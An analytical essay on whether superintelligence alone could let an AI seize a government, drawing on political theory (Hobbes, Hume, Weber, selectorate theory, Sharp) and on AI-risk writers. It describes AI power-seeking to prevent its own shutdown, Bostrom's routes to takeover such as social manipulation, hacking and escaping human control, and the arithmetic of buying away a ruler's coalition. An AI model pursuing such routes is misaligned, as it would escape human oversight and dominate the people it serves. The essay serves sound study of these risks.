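# Whether superior intelligence alone would let an AI take over a government, and what else political power requires

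## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of a state, or of humanity's future, against the will of the people they displace. Whether one could happen depends in part on what obstacles a system running in a data centre would face in taking control of a state, even if it reasoned better than any human.

Some writers on AI risk think a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would face few obstacles to taking over a government, or would soon overcome them, perhaps through persuasion, money, or a technology nobody else had thought of. Others think it would still lack nearly everything it needed. A state acts through soldiers who obey, offices that function, and a public that goes along with both, and nobody acquires these just by thinking well. If the first group is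 right, whoever builds a superintelligence has already done most of what a transfer of power requires. If the second is right, what people connect AI systems to matters more than how clever the systems become.

The two camps often talk past each other because they mean different things by "intelligence" and by "power".

### Intelligence, and why success is no part of it

Intelligence here means cognitive ability, which is skill at reasoning, learning, planning and understanding, including understanding people. A forecaster uses it to work out from a storm track and tide tables that water will reach the high street by four in the morning, and a neighbour uses it to realise that the old man at number nine will refuse to leave without his dog. The definition has to include understanding people, or the sceptics would win the argument too easily, since a machine that could only do algebra would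 obviously not run a country.

The definition of intelligence used here deliberately leaves out success, although the best-known definition in AI research centres on it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for the features that dozens of earlier definitions shared and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as one of the closest things researchers have to a consensus. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wrote that the greater an individual's capacity to succeed at various goals, the greater its intelligence. Defining intelligence this way is sensible for their purpose, which was to find a measure that works for machines as well as people.

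Defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals across many environments is useless for the question about governments. Taking over a government is a goal, and a state is an environment. A superintelligence, defined as far better than any human at reaching goals in nearly every environment, could therefore take over a government by definition, and no fact about armies or elections could count against it. The definition also produces strange rankings, with Stalin at the top of the human list, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026).

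That complaint is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, who asked for success across a wide range of environments, since Stalin had the Soviet state behind him in only one. But their definition still doesn't suit this question, because it makes success part of intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, also by Legg and Hutter, quotes an older definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability to reason, plan and solve problems. That definition leaves open what the capability gets its owner, which is the question here. An AI could be intelligent enough to know which argument would win over a general and still fail to persuade the general, because that may depend on who is asking.

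Some of this ability already exists. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. In October OpenAI had released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it gave its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of the 372 fully solved at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls frontier systems superhuman at this kind of work. For software,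 the usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a rise from about five hours to about twelve between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, though the plausible range for the later one was 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

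The ability is uneven, and its gaps make it less likely to carry over to politics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and can't be scored automatically, and the agents it tested did worse as tasks got messier. Governing is among the messiest kinds of work. As of December 2026, then, "superior intelligence" describes only some of what the best systems do, and the term leaves out much of a ruler's work.

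### Political power and what holds it up

Political power is the ability to make binding decisions for a society and have them carried out. In the storm example, the forecaster knows that the town must be empty by midnight. The mayor orders it emptied, the buses fill, and the police turn cars away from the coast road. However good the forecast is, the mayor, not the forecaster, has political power in this matter.

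Hardly anyone in the town has looked up what the law allows a mayor to do. People pack because they believe a mayor may order them to leave in an emergency, and the officer at the roadblock acts on the same belief. Legitimacy here means the belief, among the ruled and those who enforce the ruler's orders, that the ruler has a right to their obedience, even if that belief is mistaken.

Command is the ability to give orders to armed forces and have them obeyed. Suppose the water rises faster than expected and the president sends for the army. If the troops stay in their barracks, the president lacks command, even if the constitution names the president commander-in-chief, which gives the president a legal right to command them.

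Meanwhile, somebody has to open the schools as shelters, find the list of residents who cannot walk, and pay the hotels. Institutional control is the ability to direct the offices, courts, budgets and records through which a state does such things. A town clerk sometimes has more of it than a new mayor. A ruler also needs followers, the people whose work, obedience or support the ruler depends on. Tonight the mayor's followers are the bus drivers, the constables and the clerk, and at the next election they will be the people who knock on doors for the mayor.

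Someone can have institutional control without command, though the two are easy to confuse because in a settled country the same people usually have both. An AI that drafted every letter a ministry sent would have a share of institutional control, possibly a large one, but no command.

### "Power to" and "power over"

The literature on AI risk mostly uses "power" in a looser sense. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) adopts the usual working definition from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which treats power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Money and control of computing or energy technology both count. Bales then separates two ideas that this usage blurs: "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power over", the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not.

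One person can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, and so can the patients. "Power over" is always exercised over someone, but it need not harm them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the players' consent and for their good. This coach doesn't disempower the team. Only illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always takes something from the people under it. Bales uses "illegitimate" as a moral term, which depends on whether the powerful can ignore the interests of those beneath them. Legitimacy as defined above depends on what people believe, so a well-loved tyrant is legitimate in that sense but not in Bales's.

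An AI could become very rich and very capable while people went on running their own states. Bales uses the distinction to show the flaw in a short argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a great many goals are easier to reach with more money, resources and technology. That thesis is about "power to", but the argument also assumes that power gained by one party is lost by another, which is true only of domination. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises use "power" in different senses.

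Things might go badly, and Bales gives two better versions of the argument for why. An AI might want power over people as a means, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Or it might deprive people of resources while gaining the power to do things itself, since land, minerals and factories are limited. How bad either outcome gets depends largely on how far-reaching the AI's goals are. A trading system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute would gain nothing from controlling a country, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might.

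Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire power when they seek it, and asks how that would affect people. The paper therefore offers no evidence that intelligence gives an AI power over anyone. It does establish that the step from capability to control needs a separate argument. Political power is largely power over other people, so an AI's brilliance in science, or even its success in earning money, doesn't show whether it could rule.

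### Three outcomes under one name

People who worry about AI "taking over" may have any of three things in mind.

In an AI takeover in the strict sense, the AI itself takes control. This AI is usually assumed to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people seizes power, using AI in place of human supporters. In gradual disempowerment, officials and voters hand authority to AI systems a piece at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed, until they can no longer take it back. Bales mentions a similar case, in which AI is used so widely that people struggle to understand their world well enough to steer it.

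The three scenarios start from different positions. People plotting a coup with AI may already hold office or military rank, but they lack enough people willing to help. Their AI has to be obedient and competent at the jobs people would refuse to do, but it need not be smarter than anyone. In a gradual handover, the AI gets its authority from institutions that already have legitimacy, and it may gain some of that legitimacy too. Only a takeover by an AI that begins without office, troops or supporters tests whether superior intelligence is enough by itself. A tax authority that lets software decide audits is therefore evidence about the handover, but rather weak evidence about the takeover.

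The end states also differ. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for a condition in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, either democratically or through the whims of a single dictator. A dictator who rules with obedient machines disenfranchises everyone else, but humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because one human still influences those decisions.

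Handing power to an AI can also make a later takeover possible. Bales lists the claims that bear on whether radical disempowerment is likely, one of which is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven AI systems. Radical disempowerment could happen without every claim on the list being true. But if a takeover scenario depends on that handover, intelligence alone doesn't explain the takeover, because people gave the AI access and its ability explains only what it did next.

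### Taking a government and running one

A coup is an illegal attempt to seize the top of a government, usually by people inside the state, and it can be over in a night. Governing comes afterwards and continues indefinitely. If a group seizes the parliament building and the television station on Sunday, an early sign of whether it governs is whether customs officers come to work on Monday.

An AI would face the same gap, and some of Bales's writing on force and trade is relevant to it. People whom an AI coerces will plausibly fight back. They may try to shut it down or use the AI systems they still control against it. They may also find allies among its competitors, unless one system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or dominate every rival. Conquest harms human nations even when they win, and trade is often a less damaging way to benefit from another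 country's work. An AI that needed human labour might do better to pay for it. It would then have influence, perhaps a great deal, without having overthrown a government.

Bales argues that an AI has reason to control people only within a middle band of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't control them, while a stronger one would gain little by ruling because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. This complication applies even more to governing than to seizing power. Bales leaves open whether the band exists, since any AI able to dominate people might already be past needing them.

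An AI above the band could still cause a catastrophe. If its goals had no limit, it might take the resources that people live on, which would not require legitimacy, followers or giving orders. The state would then cease to exist or cease to matter, rather than come under the AI's control. Objections based on what a ruler needs from the ruled therefore carry weight if an AI means to govern people, but much less if it could do without them.

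## What political theory says a ruler needs

Political theorists have mostly explained a ruler's power by what other people do for the ruler, and much less by the ruler's own qualities. They disagree about which people matter and why those people cooperate. Nearly all of them had human rulers in mind, who sleep, age and die, so some of their conclusions may apply only to human rulers.

### Power that other people supply

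In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of getting some future good. Some power is natural, such as strength, eloquence or an exceptional mind. The rest, which he called instrumental, consists of money, reputation, friends and luck. People get these through natural power or by chance, then use them to get more power.

Hobbes ranked highest the combined power of a great many people, united by consent in one person who can use it at will. A state has this kind of power. The person may be "natural or civil", so an assembly can hold it, and nothing in the definition excludes a machine. But the machine would still need the people's consent. Hobbes's account is compatible with the expectation that a superior mind would earn money and a reputation and use both to get more. But he held that even money is power only when its owner shares it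 generously, because that wins friends and servants, whereas a rich miser just attracts envy.

Much of political power depends on appearances. Hobbes thought a reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it. He also thought people hand over government more willingly to someone known for prudence in peace and war. In his view, other people determine a person's worth according to what they need, so a good general is worth a lot in wartime and much less afterwards.

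Hobbes called the sciences "small power" because only people who already know a fair amount of science can recognise it in someone else. He granted that fortifications and siege engines bring power and depend on mathematics, but he thought the public credits the craftsman who builds them.

Hobbes's claim that only people who know a science can recognize it in others is less true now. Mathematicians could confirm Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer, without following it line by line, and people who understand no biology can see that a vaccine works. His remark that people mistake the midwife for the mother, crediting the maker instead of the science behind the work, still applies. If an AI designs a drug or a budget, the company or minister who delivers it may get the reputation and the followers it brings. Even if the AI were credited, a reputation for mathematics is different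 from the reputation for prudence in peace and war that Hobbes counted as power.

### Why a tyrant still has to persuade the guards

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume was surprised by how easily the few govern the many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. This applies even to despots. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

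The opinions Hume had in mind were that the government is useful and no easily available alternative would be better, that these rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. He thought greed, fear and affection were secondary reasons to obey. Rewards attract people only if they already expect the ruler to be in a position to provide them. One man's bodily strength doesn't reach far, and any further power he has to make people afraid depends on what they think, or on what they suppose everyone else thinks. People may love a ruler's wisdom, but it has little effect outside a narrow circle unless the ruler already has some public position.

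So Hume would probably have expected a very wise AI to become an admired adviser. He also doubted that wealth alone gives a group political power. If a class owns much of a country but the original constitution gives it no share in government, it has no pretext for claiming one, and the public won't support it. But if the constitution gives that class even a small share, it can easily extend its authority gradually until its power matches its property, as the House of Commons had done. On this account, an AI with a minor official role is a bigger worry than one with a large bank balance.

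Hume's argument has a gap, which he partly recognised. He wrote that authority must come before the rewards, or "at least be hoped for". If hope is enough, a ruler can start with no authority, provided that enough people expect enough others to obey. Scholars of coups treat this as a coordination problem. It gives anyone good at shaping expectations a chance to take power, even without a recognised right to rule, and intelligence includes understanding what people expect of each other.

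### What holds a staff together

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished power from rule, which Hobbes had run together. Power is the probability that someone will get their way despite resistance, whatever the reason. Rule is the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. A bank with a monopoly has power because it can dictate terms to other banks, but it rules them only if it can expect them to obey its orders whatever the content. Weber put skill in discussion in the same class as the bank's monopoly. By these definitions, an AI that won every argument would have influence, but it would not rule until people obeyed its commands. Weber admitted that the two shade into each other, as ordinary debt shades into debt slavery.

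Ruling any considerable number of people normally takes a staff who can be relied on to carry out orders. Members of the staff may obey out of habit, affection, self-interest or idealism. Weber thought that all of these together were still too weak a basis, and that a belief in the ruler's legitimacy normally has to be there as well. He distinguished three grounds for it:

- Traditional authority depends on a belief that long-standing customs are sacred, along with the status they give the ruler.
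- Charismatic authority depends on devotion to one individual's exceptional qualities, as with a prophet or a war hero.
- Legal authority depends on a belief that the rules are valid and that whoever holds office under them may give orders.

An AI would start with no tradition behind it, and intelligence can't give it a long history. Charisma looks more promising, but it exists only if followers recognise it, and they do so because of some sign or proof, originally always a miracle. An AI that cured several cancers might win followers, but they would probably drift away if the benefits stopped. Weber reports that Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and sometimes lost the throne, because bad weather suggested that heaven had withdrawn its favour.

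Under legal authority, the ruler's personal qualities hardly matter. Weber explains that people owe obedience to an impersonal order, and to an officeholder only within the limits of the office. If the law gave an AI a post, or if a minister signed its instructions, officials might follow them without having any opinion of the AI. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) describes an ideal civil servant who protests against an order that seems wrong and then, if his superior insists, carries it out as though he agreed with it. However, being right does not get an AI this kind of obedience; it has to be appointed or use someone else's appointment.

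In the same lecture, Weber describes the modern state as bringing all the means of political organisation together under one head. In older states, vassals often owned the arms and horses they fought with and could keep them at home. Modern officials own none of their equipment, and the files and guns stay behind when they leave. This favours whoever reaches the top, because there are fewer independent owners who could refuse to lend a usurper what it needs.

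Weber was not entirely consistent about pay. In the lecture he calls the fear of losing pay and honour the "final and decisive basis" of the staff's solidarity with its ruler. In the 1922 book he says purely material ties are relatively unstable. Perhaps he meant that wages keep a staff loyal from month to month, but that it also needs belief to stay loyal when they are late, though he doesn't say so.

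### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory holds that leaders keep power by rewarding their supporters. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) describe every political system by the sizes of two groups, and admit that this loses detail. The selectorate (S) is the set of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a two-party democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of it. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a dozen officers. The exact definitions are in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, an article that takes the same approach.

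A ruler of a state with revenue of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000 might need 10 supporters or 500. If the ruler shares all the revenue among them, each supporter gets 10 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Suppose a rival promises to share out the same 100. Supporters who switch risk being dropped once the rival takes office, because it needs only 10 of the 1,000 people for a small coalition, or 500 for a large one, and can choose any of them. If everyone is equally likely to be chosen, a supporter's chance of a place is 1% in the small coalition and 50% in the large one.

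| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share if the ruler hands out everything | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a place in a rival's coalition | 1% | 50% |
| Expected value of switching | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least the ruler must pay out in total | about 1 | about 50 |
| Left over for the ruler | about 99 | about 50 |

The expected value of switching is the chance of a place multiplied by what a place is worth, or (W/S) × (100/W). The W cancels, leaving 100/S, which is 0.1 in both versions. To keep everyone loyal, the ruler has to pay each supporter slightly more than 0.1, so ten supporters cost just over 1 of the 100 available. A supporter receiving a full share would lose, on average, 99% of it by switching in the small coalition, where a share is 10, and half of it in the large one. Enlarging the selectorate to 10,000 people would let the ruler keep ten supporters for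 just over 0.1 in total. This is why a dictator may welcome a huge official party whose members could replace anyone in the inner circle.

The size of the coalition also affects policy. Suppose the 100 could instead buy clean water worth 1 to each of the 1,000 people. The 500 supporters would prefer the water to 0.2 each in cash, but the ten would prefer the cash because they would get 10 each.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what an outsider with no supporters, such as an AI, would need to buy the coalition away from the ruler. A ruler under pressure can pay each of ten supporters up to 10. A 1% chance of a place in the outsider's coalition beats that only if a place is worth more than 1,000, so the outsider would need over 10,000 to share out, a hundred times the state's revenue. Against the coalition of 500, it would need only a little over 200. If supporters trusted the outsider's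 promise to keep them, anything above 100 would be enough in either case. Against a small coalition, the outsider would therefore gain far more from being trusted than from having more money.

These figures come from a much simplified model. It ignores people's dislike of risk, and any bonus a rival might pay at the time to those who help bring down the old ruler, which would make loyalty more expensive. Still, it shows how ability might matter, since a very able challenger could produce more to share out. It is much less clear that the challenger could convince a colonel who is already doing well that it would keep its promises, because the colonel may reasonably suspect that something so capable would soon have no need of colonels.

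### When people stop obeying

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, turned the same dependence into a theory of how people can bring rulers down. Sharp (1990) wrote in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers' power is "not intrinsic to them" but comes from the society they govern. He listed six sources of it: authority, the number of people who help, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources, and the means of punishment. Each depends to some degree on cooperation. If enough officials, workers and soldiers withhold it for long enough, the rulers become ordinary people. A ruler who wants detailed control over daily life needs more help than one who leaves people alone.

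A superintelligence could supply one of these six, skills and knowledge, largely by itself. That would be a real advantage, since human rulers depend on engineers and tax experts who may resign. But it would still need the other five, and Sharp thought that losing just one of them, authority, can cause a ruler to start losing the rest.

In his 1973 book *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, Gene Sharp called obedience the heart of political power. Brian Martin quotes this in his review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* and calls Sharp's view a consent theory in which consent includes passive acquiescence. In this sense, even a shopkeeper who keeps quiet because the police took his brother is consenting. The theory therefore explains how a regime might fall better than it explains why most people usually don't try to topple one.

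Sharp argued that refusal works only if it is widespread and continues under repression, and if people have organisations that can act independently of the state, such as unions, churches, parties or town councils. Without these organisations, a united minority can deal with a disorganised majority one person at a time. The effect of refusal also depends on how much the rulers need the people who refuse. In a fourteenth-century Chinese fable by Liu Ji, an old man lives on fruit that his monkeys gather under threat of flogging. One night the monkeys leave for good and he starves, which would not have happened if he could pick his own fruit.

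Sources of revenue can have a similar effect on human governments. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled leaders facing revolution, who can either suppress freedoms that help people organise, such as free assembly, or keep the peace by providing more public goods. Their choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. A government funded by an oil field loses less revenue when it closes universities and bans meetings than one funded by taxes on educated workers.

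### Whose belief a ruler needs

None of these theorists thought that a ruler needs everyone's support. Surveys can provide some evidence about whether people would accept a machine as their ruler, but even widespread refusal would not prove that an AI could not rule.

Hume wrote that a government is secure when belief in its usefulness prevails among people generally, "or among those who have the force in their hands". Weber went further, arguing that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy if his guards share his interests and his subjects are helpless. Sharp, the most optimistic about ordinary people, granted that loyal police and soldiers can punish the rest of the population. In the example with ten supporters, the ruler stays in office even though the other 990 members of the selectorate get nothing.

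None of these theorists allows for a ruler whom nobody follows willingly. Weber adds that even a ruler with no claim on his subjects' loyalty needs some basis for his staff's loyalty. Sharp makes the same point about the police, who need something besides the threat of punishment to keep them working together. Wider legitimacy makes ruling easier and brings more than grudging compliance, which matters if the ruler wants good engineers or honest tax returns. But the support of the enforcers may be enough for a ruler just to stay in office.

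Theorists disagree about how to secure that support. Weber considers guards unreliable if they serve only for pay. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and their colleagues argue that pay works well as long as the guards fear that a new ruler would cut them off. The two views are hard to tell apart in quiet times, when the guards are both paid and reasonably convinced of the ruler's right to give orders. If pay is enough, an AI with money and a credible promise to keep paying could gain command. But if the guards must also believe in its right to give orders, money won't be enough, and a brilliant record in science may not persuade them.

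An AI that wanted to govern would still need consent, though from far fewer people than a whole nation. Those people would be the ones with weapons and keys, and they often have the most to lose from a change of ruler.

### Claims that assume a mortal ruler

Some of these claims would hold for any ruler of people, while others might not apply to an AI. If ruling means that people obey, then whoever rules them needs their obedience, whether the ruler is a king or a program. But the claim that a ruler needs human enforcers rests on the fact that enforcers have always been human, and Hannah Arendt already saw robot soldiers as the possible exception. Sharp's general strike works only on a ruler who needs the strikers' work. Hume's remark about the short reach of one man's body applies only to a ruler with a human body.

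Hobbes built his political theory on the vulnerability of even the strongest people. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Nobody is so strong that others have to accept them as master. People therefore live in fear of one another until they agree on a common power, which they do partly because they fear death.

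Hobbes thought minds were even more equal than bodies, but only after setting aside science, "which very few have, and but in few things". He thereby left out the ability in which AI systems have advanced furthest. He took the remaining ability, prudence, to be simply experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. That argument fails for a system that runs as ten thousand copies and can pool what they learn. Hobbes also noticed that people will readily call others wittier or more learned than themselves but hardly ever wiser. If he was right, many people would concede that an AI is better at physics and still not take its advice on how to run the country.

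In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI without feelings could in principle count as a person for the purposes of political justice, though they don't think any present system does. They point out that political theory has assumed persons are mortal, embodied, vulnerable, roughly equal and dependent on one another. The liberal philosopher John Rawls included some of these assumptions in his "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. People live together on one territory, resources are moderately scarce, and no one can dominate the rest, because anyone can be attacked and others can unite to block anyone's plans. The last condition is close to Hobbes's premise that people are roughly equal in power.

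An artificial person might split into many copies and merge them again, restore itself from a backup, and carry on indefinitely. Physical threats wouldn't work on it in the usual way, although it could still be harmed or destroyed by other means. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether such a being would be roughly our equal. They also note that even a modest system with broadly human abilities could copy itself cheaply. Copying and backups could therefore break Hobbes's equality without any superior intelligence, while a brilliant system confined to one machine would be about as easy to kill as he supposed people are.

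How far Hobbes's premise fails also depends on what the AI runs on. A secret plot is unlikely to destroy an AI with copies in several countries. People acting together may still succeed, because they supply nearly all the electricity, spare parts and repairs that data centres need. As long as that is true, electricians could refuse to cooperate in the way Sharp describes, at least if they can agree to do so and know which buildings the AI depends on. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a shared need for energy is enough to make humans and AI systems depend on each other as people do.

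They worry more about an AI that can cooperate but does not need to. Aristotle remarked that gods do not need to live in the city. Hobbes's people make peace because they fear death and want a comfortable life. An AI might care about neither, which would make it harder to threaten or bargain with. This would not give it obedient subjects, but it would remove some of a ruler's reasons to treat subjects well.

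The principle of "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are easy to count, as does selectorate theory. If the law ever gave each copy of an AI a vote, the AI could form a winning coalition from its own copies, using computing power to run them instead of winning supporters.

### Could a much abler ruler be legitimate?

An AI could have legitimacy in the sense that people believe it has a right to rule, but whether it could deserve that belief is a separate question. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examined a deliberately favourable case, in which a superintelligence tries to do its job and has a limited constitutional role, such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans can suspend it, and its mandate must be renewed regularly. Rost judged this arrangement on six conditions, drawn mostly from democratic theory, and found structural failures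 on four. Better institutional design might address two of them, the tendency of the AI's mandate to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost argues that the other two would need new political theory.

Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and reasonably accept its justification. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they can see all of its reasoning but still can't follow it. Engineers might fix opacity, but Rost expects incomprehensibility to remain, because a system restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing.

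That last step seems too quick. Finding an answer and defending it are different tasks, as machine-checked proofs in mathematics show. A system might arrive at a pension policy in a way nobody could follow, then give reasons for it that any voter could weigh. But politics has no proof checker, so voters could judge whether the reasons were good but not whether they left out something important.

The remaining failure concerns freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if it is never used. By this definition, even a kind superintelligence would dominate anyone who couldn't effectively contest its decisions. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability.

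Philosophers differ on whether good results would answer both complaints. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, calls the step from "knows better" to "may give orders" the expert/boss fallacy. Wisconsin's supreme court drew a similar line in 2016, when it let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, but did not let the score decide the sentence. Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives results more weight. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge this from its record without understanding its methods. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but thinks it becomes harder to follow as the gap in ability between ruler and ruled grows. A far abler ruler changes the world in which people judge it, and can influence the statistics they use to do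 so.

Rost also argues, without relying on any theory of legitimacy, that the checks on a ruler far more intelligent than its overseers would all weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the ruler's performance for themselves. In existing institutions, one check can fail while others hold. A central bank, for example, can explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leadership.

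Critics could say that Rost's verdict was predetermined, since a test based on democratic theory is bound to fail a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do well on accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the test doesn't fail everything, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the ruler's failure on public reasons follows almost directly from how Rost describes the case.

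Even if Rost is right on every point, people might obey such a ruler anyway. They already obey central banks whose models they have never seen. In Rost's own account of how the mandate would grow, legislators see the system do well at one job and vote to give it another. In an emergency it goes beyond its powers, and they approve this afterwards because it worked. Hume described the House of Commons gradually expanding a small share of authority in much the same way. An AI that followed this path would hold legal authority in Weber's sense, and its officials would have ordinary reasons to carry out its orders, whether or not it had met Rawls's or Pettit's standards.

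## Arguments over whether intelligence can win the rest

A ruler needs soldiers, officials, money and some claim to obedience, and an AI would start with none of them. Most writers who expect a superintelligence to take over accept this, but they argue that people acquire these things by planning, persuading, earning and inventing. Since those are mental skills, they argue, a good enough mind could acquire the same things.

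### Turning one skill into another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its first full statement in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts with evolution. Humans dominate other animals because slightly better mental faculties let them pass on culture, so much greater intelligence should bring extreme power. Bostrom then names six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that would help an AI take control of the world. An online reading group's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists them:

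- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money and computing hardware
- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

An AI wouldn't need all six abilities at the start, because it could use some to get others. If it were good at AI research, it could give itself social skills. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion pointed out that a very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and an inventive one could earn the money to pay them.

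Some of these conversions look harder than others. An AI that improves its own mathematics can check the result by computer, but it can't easily tell whether it has become better at winning over generals without trying to persuade some, and they may notice the attempt.

Bostrom also defined these superpowers very strictly. An AI has one only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Few people would doubt that a machine more persuasive than every politician, priest and advertiser put together could find followers, so the argument depends largely on whether any machine will reach that level. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his premise as the claim that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth, including people.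 Sceptics mostly dispute that it would have the physical means.

They also dispute the starting point about evolution. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, imagines a Stone Age genius and an average American today. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace (2022) explains in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the American benefits from the discoveries of everyone who lived in between, and from banks and communications that let strangers work together. If human power comes from these shared discoveries and systems, an AI would gain almost nothing from matching one person's intelligence alone.

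Grace doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI can read much of what people have written and would probably coordinate better than humans do. But what anyone gets from a society also depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or let them vote, and people might refuse an AI all of these.

The same reasoning applies to how much a somewhat superhuman AI could do alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace allowed an exception for work in which only the best performer counts, such as solving the hardest mathematical problems. In such work, the first AI to become even slightly better than the best human would surpass all of humanity. Running a country is more like the Manhattan Project because it takes the work of a great many people, though one good mind might still make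 a large difference to a negotiation.

### Predicting the winner without knowing the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would end up killing everyone, and that people would lose any fight with it. They say they can predict that it would win but not how, just as someone playing a strong chess engine can predict the result but not the engine's moves. They also think that lacking a body wouldn't hold it back, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

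This argument is harder to refute than Bostrom's list, since closing off one route leaves the others open. It is also harder to test, because no particular obstacle counts against it. Its strength depends on how much the world resembles chess. Patel argues that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and the pieces always move as directed. A decent amateur can beat the world's best engine if the engine starts with only its king and pawns, and an AI without office or troops is closer to that position than to an equal start.

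Politics does resemble chess in being competitive. Grace notes that being slightly better than an opponent can help in a contest, however good both already are, so a superhuman player could win. But the opponent may have AI as well. If superhuman prosecutors face superhuman defence lawyers, the verdicts may be much the same as before. An AI would therefore gain most from its ability if it were far ahead of every other system, or if the others took its side.

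### Ordinary ability in enormous numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, its developer can use the same computers to run many copies.

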